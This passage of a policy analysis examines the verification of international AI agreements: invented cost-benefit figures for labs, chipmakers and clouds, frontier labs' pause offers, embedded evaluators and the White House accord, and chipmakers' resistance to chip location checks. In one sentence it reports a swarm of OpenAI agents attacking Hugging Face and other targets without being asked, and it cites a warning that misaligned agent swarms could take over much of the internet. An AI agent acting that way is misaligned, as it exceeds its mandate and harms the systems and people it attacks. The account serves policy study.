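On the left, *q* is the chance that the agreement really binds the company's rivals, and *R* is the value to the company if it does. *E* is the gain from rivals' higher costs, *P* is the value of avoiding stricter rules, and *M* is the profit from new sales. On the right, λ is the chance that verification leaks the company's secrets, *S* is the damage from a leak, *C* is the cost of compliance, and *L* is the profit from lost sales, including sales that the agreement prevents. Public trust has no separate term, but it increases *P* if it reduces pressure for new laws, and *M* if it attracts customers.

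The figures in the next table are invented to show how the rule works. They are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Frontier lab | Chipmaker | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals bound, *qR* | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Rivals' higher costs, *E* | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Stricter rules avoided, *P* | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| New sales, *M* | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| **Total gains** | **470** | **370** | **200** |
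| Leaks, λ*S* | 0.1 × 4,000 = 400 | 0.02 × 2,500 = 50 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Compliance, *C* | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Lost sales, *L* | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| **Total losses** | **550** | **750** | **270** |
| **Position** | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

The lab worries most about leaks. If negotiators choose a less revealing method that halves λ to 0.05, the lab's losses fall to 350 and it supports the scheme. It would accept a method somewhat worse at catching cheats, as long as *q* stayed above 0.18. If negotiators removed the extra burden on small developers, the lab would lose the 20 from *E*, which is not enough to change its mind at the original *q*.

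Arms control offers a precedent for verification that protects secrets. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology about an X-ray scanner that the United States and the Soviet Union developed for a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used it on rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. The scanner measured a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without revealing secret parts of the design.

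The cloud provider in the example would switch to supporting the scheme if the treaty let it sell its own monitoring system as a compliance service. If this raised *M* from 50 to 200, its gains would reach 350, against losses of 270. Its gains without *qR* would still be 320, so it would support the scheme even if *q* were zero and the scheme restrained nobody. Negotiators could win its support more safely by making inspections quicker. If *C* fell from 150 to 60, its losses would be 180 and its gains 200. Without the 30 from *qR*, it would oppose the scheme again.

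The rule leaves out a lot. Executives may care about safety for its own sake, and a company such as Google would have to combine the positions of the lab, the chipmaker and the cloud provider. A company can also misjudge *q* or λ, and it has a reason to exaggerate λ to negotiators.

### Conditional export controls

The chipmaker needs a different offer because its largest loss is sales. Under conditional export controls, a government lets companies sell chips to more countries if buyers can prove where the chips are or how they use them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that this would preserve foreign markets for American firms and improve security without extra government spending.

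Suppose access to new countries raises the chipmaker's *M* from 100 to 400, and existing customers accept the checks in return for a reliable supply, reducing *L* from 600 to 300. The chipmaker now gains 670 and loses 450, so it supports the scheme. Neither change would be enough alone. If it won the new customers but lost as many old ones as before, it would gain 670 and lose 750. A treaty could reserve access for countries that accept inspections, which would also encourage more countries to join.

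A January 2025 US rule, since withdrawn, made some export approvals depend on whether the applicant could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and it mentioned timed location signals as a possible method. But rebuilding.tech points out that an exception let each company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year, so smugglers could have spread their orders among many small buyers.

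In January 2026 the US government allowed some chip sales to China on several conditions. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before export, buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to US customers, according to *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. The laboratory test confirms what a chip can do but not where it ends up, so a treaty would need further checks after delivery.

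A US bill summarised in Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern* would require officials, before approving a chip sale, to certify that it included a verifiable way to ensure that the buyer was not helping a rival country's military or intelligence services. A location check alone could not prove this.

These offers work only if the chipmaker could not make the sales anyway. Otherwise, the checks add a cost and bring in no new customers. An outright ban also removes the incentive. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders have agreed to add a measure to the annual defense bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the measure becomes law, making those chips verifiable would not win Nvidia sales in China during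 that time, though it might elsewhere.

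## What have the frontier labs said and done?

A lab gives up nothing by praising a treaty that nobody has written. The value of its public statements as evidence depends on whether it promised to act alone or only if others did too, whether keeping the promise requires any sacrifice now, and whether an outsider could tell if it broke the promise. A sincere lab and a cynical one could both make a promise that is conditional, requires no sacrifice now and is impossible to check. All the promises so far are voluntary, so they show how labs behave before any government has asked them to accept binding international inspections.

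### An inspection body and a conditional pause

In the May 2023 blog post *Governance of superintelligence*, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the IAEA. They wrote that it should be able to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They thought that tracking compute and energy use would help to find such projects, and that companies could voluntarily start doing what the authority might later require. Governments would have to create the authority, and the post did not commit OpenAI to admitting inspectors in the meantime.

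Anthropic made a more specific offer in June 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May, and warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause if there were a way to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

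That offer leaves Anthropic a lot of room to back out. "Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the company did not say which developers count as near the frontier, so a Chinese lab some months behind might or might not qualify. Any developer that did could release Anthropic from the offer by refusing. If six developers had to agree, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all six would agree only 26% of the time. Real decisions would not be independent, since each acceptance makes the next one easier, but a single refusal would still be enough to end the deal.

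Anthropic wrote that a pause would be hard to verify because developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and the inputs have many other uses. Whoever secretly continued could also take the lead. A credible pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Arms control treaties have solved comparable problems, but Anthropic noted that they took decades, and it thought there would be less time for AI.

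The company also considered pausing alone, which it could do immediately, but argued that this would mainly put a different lab in front. It did commit to researching verification systems on its own and to convening policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. This work takes some money and staff time, and outsiders can see whether it happens, but it doesn't restrain the company's AI development.

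### The employees' letter

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted governments involved because, they said, competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

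Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI's statement was more cautious than Anthropic's. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

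An early tally by Andrew Trask, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, shows how support varied.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares look small partly because the staff totals probably include many people who don't do research. Mowshowitz points out that senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment also signed. xAI, the AI developer now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

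The wording attracted signatures by leaving much undefined. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that "emerging risks" could refer to AI models that break into other companies' computers or to AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. But the ambiguity also means that the signers have not agreed on what a treaty should limit, and inspectors cannot check a limit until somebody defines it.

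Some signers were more definite in their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by disclosing more about their training runs, internal use of models and pace of progress, while governments built the capacity for verified international agreements. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

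### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond preparation and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

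His plan had three parts:

- Each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

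Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

This commitment does better on the three tests than anything before it. It did not depend on other labs, and it has a downside for Anthropic, because outsiders can now see its methods and mistakes. The evaluators can also check what Anthropic tells the public, but everyone else has to rely on what the evaluators are free to publish and on their staying independent of the company that hosts them.

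A treaty would need more than evaluators' reports on safety practices. The evaluators could probably notice a large undeclared training run, but they would see only the sites and systems that the company opened to them. A foreign government would have to trust both the evaluators and the company's account of what it had shown them.

Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would follow, though outsiders cannot check that promise until the evaluators arrive. He also welcomed a federal framework for safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk agreed that AI development should slow down but did not commit SpaceX to anything an outsider could check.

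Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Verification also gets harder in roughly that order. Inspectors can test a finished model for dangerous knowledge without learning how its developer built it. To enforce a speed limit, they would have to know how a lab uses unreleased models in its own research, which is among its most sensitive information.

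### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to use independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to work to stop those systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also lists internal controls and board oversight among the commitments.

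Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, wrote most of the pledge. The idea came from his conversation with the Speaker of the House at the previous week's state dinner for President Xi, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

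Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Any treaty that required counting chips would need both companies, since they run two of the largest clouds. Signing this accord would have done little to help such a treaty, because the accord's terms cover how AI systems behave, not who holds the chips or what they compute.

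The accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei's plan for global coordination therefore lacked support from the only government that could propose it on his company's behalf.

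In early December the six companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
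| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap, but it will be much harder for them to judge whether its internal standards are good. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before any audit is complete.

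The accord also sets no limit on training that an auditor could check, so a foreign government would learn little from even a thorough audit about whether an American lab was complying with a treaty. The audit could still be useful practice, because labs that have never admitted outsiders would have to work out which rooms, records and staff to make available.

### A speed limit of fourteen days

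At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The principles would bind every frontier lab in the country, but until Congress acts, compliance can't be checked and they impose no burden on Anthropic.

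Effective immediately, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next one. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

If a lab finishes a new model every 90 days and each model depends on the one before, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days stretches it to between 150 and 180 days and slows progress by 40% to 50%. Researchers can keep using older models during the wait, so the true effect would be smaller in both cases. A lab worried about competitors could plausibly accept the short wait unilaterally but would want the long one to bind all labs.

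Checking either measure takes inside access. An embedded evaluator could compare the date Anthropic finished a model with the date researchers first used it, neither of which is public, as long as the company did not decide when a model counts as finished. Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though other news may have contributed and some investors may have liked the caution.

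In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Five months earlier, the company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want an option while doubting that anyone could use it. Amodei's "pacing" also means slower progress without a halt to training. But a negotiator drafting a verified pause would now have to ask Anthropic whether its June offer still stands.

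### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese labs

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should start with an international scientific panel and might one day need an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI. Three years later, Google signed the White House accord. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed the employees' letter, but Mowshowitz names only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that endorsed the letter.

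Meta's position rests mainly on the accord Zuckerberg drafted. He described it to reporters as a start the whole industry could agree on. That leaves open whether Meta would accept inspectors chosen by someone else or limits on the size of its models.

Chinese labs have said less about verified limits, at least in the commitments that Western companies have joined. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with 15 other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. No international body checks these thresholds. Zhipu's signature shows that a Chinese developer will join a common statement with American rivals, but opening its data centers to them would be a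 much bigger step.

The White House accord involved no Chinese company. A Chinese lab is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors before its government does, so its silence is weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty. Anthropic's June offer may still depend on these labs, because it requires well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

American labs also make it harder to persuade China to accept a treaty. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. The Decoder described his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". If a treaty froze each side's compute while those controls remained, Beijing could reasonably conclude that inspectors were protecting an American lead.

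### How the commitments compare

| Commitment | Conditional on others? | Cost to the company now? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inspection body, 2023 | Yes, governments must create it | None | Nothing to check yet |
| Anthropic's offer to slow or pause, June 2026 | Yes, other frontier developers must verifiably do so | Some research on verification | Not until verification systems exist |
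| Company endorsements of the employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes, the US government must lead | Very little | Only that the companies made them |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | No | Staff time, exposure of methods and mistakes | Yes, by the evaluators |
| OpenAI's promise of evaluators, September 2026 | No | None until they start | Yes, once they start |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Auditors and internal teams | Partly, through public announcements |
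| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | No | Slower research | Only with inside access |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026 | No | A later model | Only with inside access |
| Amodei's legislative principles, November 2026 | Yes, Congress must act | None | Yes, if they become law |

The commitments that would restrain a company most depend on what others do. This does not show bad faith, because in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab that prefers mutual restraint to a race still does better by advancing until its rivals are bound. But a lab that never intends to slow down would make the same offer, expecting never to have to honor it. Unilateral measures are therefore better evidence of motive, even though they restrain less.

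### Marketing or sincerity

A sceptic might point to Anthropic's commercial interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had filed a draft of its share offering in early June, the same month it conditionally offered to pause. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and warnings about a product's power can also serve as advertising. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

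The political pressure on the companies also fits this reading. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Nine days after the poll closed, six companies had an accord with no penalties, and one of them had written most of it. They agreed on its first deadlines a month before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, expects that change to shape the rules for 2027.

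Commercial self-interest alone does not easily explain some of what the labs and their employees have said and done. A company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to invite outsiders to look for problems in the months before it went public. OpenAI said it would delay its own share offering beyond this year while it continued its safety work. Hundreds of employees whose pay may depend on their company's growth asked for the means to slow it. Amodei also took positions opposite to those a company trying to head off legislation would normally take. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that a federal law should mostly leave states free to pass stricter ones, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

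Anthropic has not always acted in line with that position. In October, Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part. Mowshowitz, who supports much of what Amodei proposes, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes does not.

The labs have done little on their own, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are sincere. If Amodei is right that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay look very modest. Fear of losing the lead to a less careful rival could explain such small steps, but not why OpenAI had only just promised to let outside evaluators in, more than three years after it proposed international inspectors. Letting evaluators in needed no treaty,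 and OpenAI could choose how much rivals learned as a result.

The two readings also fit some companies better than others. Anthropic has accepted burdens that the accord did not require, which is hard to explain by a desire for publicity alone. Meta and SpaceX have so far endorsed little beyond the accord and general calls for caution, so a wish to avoid regulation would be enough to explain their participation. The employees who signed the letter may also want something different from the executives at their own company who would have to negotiate over inspections.

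## Why have chipmakers opposed location checks?

Chipmakers have had an actual bill to respond to, while the labs have mostly been responding to ideas. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of the US House introduced in May 2025, would require a way of checking that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. The bill is a domestic export control that would cover only chips sold abroad, but a treaty that counted chips would probably rely on much of the same technology. In public, the chip industry has objected mainly on grounds of security and feasibility, but its worry about losing foreign customers is better supported by evidence than either objection.

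### What the bill requires

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate". Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the bill. Exporters would have to report credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3447*. Commerce would also spend a year assessing other security features and could require suitable ones within the following two years. It could keep a record of each chip's current location and end user, according to PolicyRisk's *HR3447*.

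Legislators loosened these terms as they revised the bill. A U.S. House amendment in August 2025 roughly doubled the deadline. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 requires proof that chips have not been diverted but no longer requires a location feature (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
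|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that verify location |
| Amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion, as far as practicable |

A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives already accepted periodic site audits, company certifications and location signals as methods, though it limited certification to American companies that kept secure control of their chips. The committee's version, which passed 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, requires only one method and lets the Commerce Department choose it. A lenient department could therefore implement the law without requiring a new feature in any chip.

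Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer might know when to expect them. Rehman also assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' US trade group, lengthened the deadline. It may have, but the longer deadline was in the text by August 2025, seven months before the association's best-known criticism of the bill.

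The bill also restricts what Commerce may require. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft as prohibiting any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft exempts consumer hardware and postpones more invasive measures, such as throttling a chip's performance, until after a feasibility study. The words "without due process" leave room for a later rule that allows disabling a chip with a court order or some other procedure.

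### How a timing check works

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a chip sold to a cloud provider in Malaysia is still in the region.

1. A server at a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
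3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. This assumes that the secret key has never left the chip.

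A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Cables rarely run in straight lines, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays, so a chip 300 km away may take as long to answer as one 1,000 km away. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot show that someone has moved it. Using several servers narrows down the possible locations, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip must be within all of those distances.

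The precision a verifier needs depends on geography. Hanoi is a little over 100 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip replied within about one millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy corresponds to a round trip of roughly a third of a millisecond, which requires a server close to the chip.

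Even a perfect location check cannot show what a chip is computing or who is renting it, and a Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. A chip that is switched off, or on a network with no outside connection, does not respond to the check. Audits work better for isolated sites, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, defends the choice of methods.

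### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, both Beijing and Washington were suspicious of Nvidia. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator alleged "serious security issues" and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

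About a week later, Nvidia published a reply by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The reply appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber had to reassure Chinese customers that Nvidia's chips contained no hidden controls while persuading American politicians not to require any. If Congress had required location features, those customers would have found his reassurance much harder to believe.

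Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* does not name the Chip Security Act. Its arguments are nearly all about secret access and remote disabling, so they apply only partly to location checks. Tom's Hardware nevertheless read it as a plea to abandon hardware tracking too.

Reber has good reason to warn that a remote off switch for chips would be "a gift to hackers". Anyone who gained control of it could shut down hospitals and traffic systems as well as AI laboratories, and owners could not easily remove a flaw built into the hardware. Baker and colleagues described a similar danger with chips that refuse forbidden work.

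Reporting a location requires much less than a kill switch does. The chip has to sign a number and send it back, and the verifier needs no power to change what the chip does. The software that answers could still contain a bug, and spies or saboteurs would value a list of where every advanced chip sits. Those risks are good reasons to have outsiders test the software and to protect the list, but they don't justify treating a location report as a kill switch.

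Reber's example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill. Clipper is a good warning about government confidence in untested security hardware, but its purpose was to give the government access to private messages, while a location check needs no access to a customer's data.

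Consent is a harder problem. Reber accepts monitoring software that the user controls, and rejects the comparison with features for finding a lost phone because phone owners choose to turn those on. User control is reasonable for a product but poor for verification, because smugglers would turn the software off and governments would be left monitoring the honest buyers they least need to check.

The fear that location checks would lead to remote disabling has some basis. A US lawmaker's proposal earlier in 2025 combined location verification with restrictions on whether a chip could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act, now plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect, Newsroom America reports. The current bill's restriction on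 disabling directly addresses Nvidia's worry, but a later Congress could remove it.

The H20 summons is the best support for Reber's warning that hidden controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The Chinese regulator objected to features that Nvidia denied existed, before any American law required them. Its objection is independent evidence that the concern is real, even though Nvidia has a commercial interest in raising it.

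### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different view in technical discussions about the bill. Foster summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview.

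This account comes only from Foster, who wants the bill to pass. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Other evidence makes it plausible, however. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports, citing two people, that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centers for security.

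Nvidia had also said in 2025 that it could not track its products after sale, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. These statements could all be true, because they may describe different systems. A company that has no tracking system today may still be able to build one. It may also be able to build one that works for cooperative customers with good internet connections, without knowing how it would perform on millions of chips around the world. "Untested" was a fair description of the large system in March 2026, but "potentially infeasible" is so hedged that almost no evidence could refute it.

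Trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. As a compromise, Commerce could require the check on a few thousand chips in several countries, publish how often it wrongly failed to clear a chip, and expand the programme if the results were good. That should be acceptable to an association worried only about reliability.

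Whatever the difficulties of timing signals, the whole bill can hardly be called infeasible, because auditors can count chips without any new technology. Nvidia already sends people to customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still there. Congress had in effect offered this simpler method by listing audits eight months before the association's criticism. The association still objected, which suggests that it was worried about more than the technology. Its opposition is not evidence of bad faith, since audits also cost money and irritate customers.

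### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has since supplied much of the evidence on whether location checks are feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate what country a chip is in. The software estimates location from routine operating data and from how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

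On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require non-U.S. neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The companies would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, audits them. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin, according to Voltgrid News.

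Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that Fist estimated exist worldwide. This is still far beyond the scale of a laboratory prototype, and it shows that software can locate some chips that customers have already installed, without new hardware. That helps a treaty, since waiting for new chips would take years.

The figure is weaker evidence about cheating, because the customers running the software so far have been volunteers, and presumably few of them had anything to hide. The neocloud requirement should provide better evidence because some providers will be less willing, but it won't cover smugglers who never registered as cloud companies.

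The requirement also changes Nvidia's position. It is consistent with Reber's opposition to kill switches, because the software reports on chips and Nvidia has not said that it can disable them. It is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier insistence that such tools be optional, because a neocloud outside the United States will now have to accept monitoring if it wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

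Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at first said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, the Center for AI Safety reports. He later told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Political pressure probably had much to do with the change. House investigators questioned him for more than 11 hours on December 1 about the company's business dealings, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. Huang maintains that Nvidia has complied with export controls. But the company earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or passes it to a smuggler, so without outside pressure it has a weak financial incentive to look for diversion.

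Nvidia would also benefit if Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply with the new law. It would then supply both the chips and the system for checking them, while its competitors would have to build their own checking systems.

### The bill's progress and the other chipmakers

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include three chip measures in the bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

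On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and names three bills in the package:

- The AI Overwatch Act contains the 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, along with language on remote access to chips in other countries.
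- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law, but as of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text. The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring matters for a treaty because the law will produce little new evidence about timing checks if the Commerce Department accepts inventory monitoring instead.

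*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, joined Nvidia in September in lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defense bill's rules on chip exports to China. Those rules included the Overwatch Act's sales limits, so the lobbying does not show what AMD thinks of location checks alone. ActuIA expected Foster's proposal to require both AMD and Intel to add tracking features, making chips more complex and expensive to produce.

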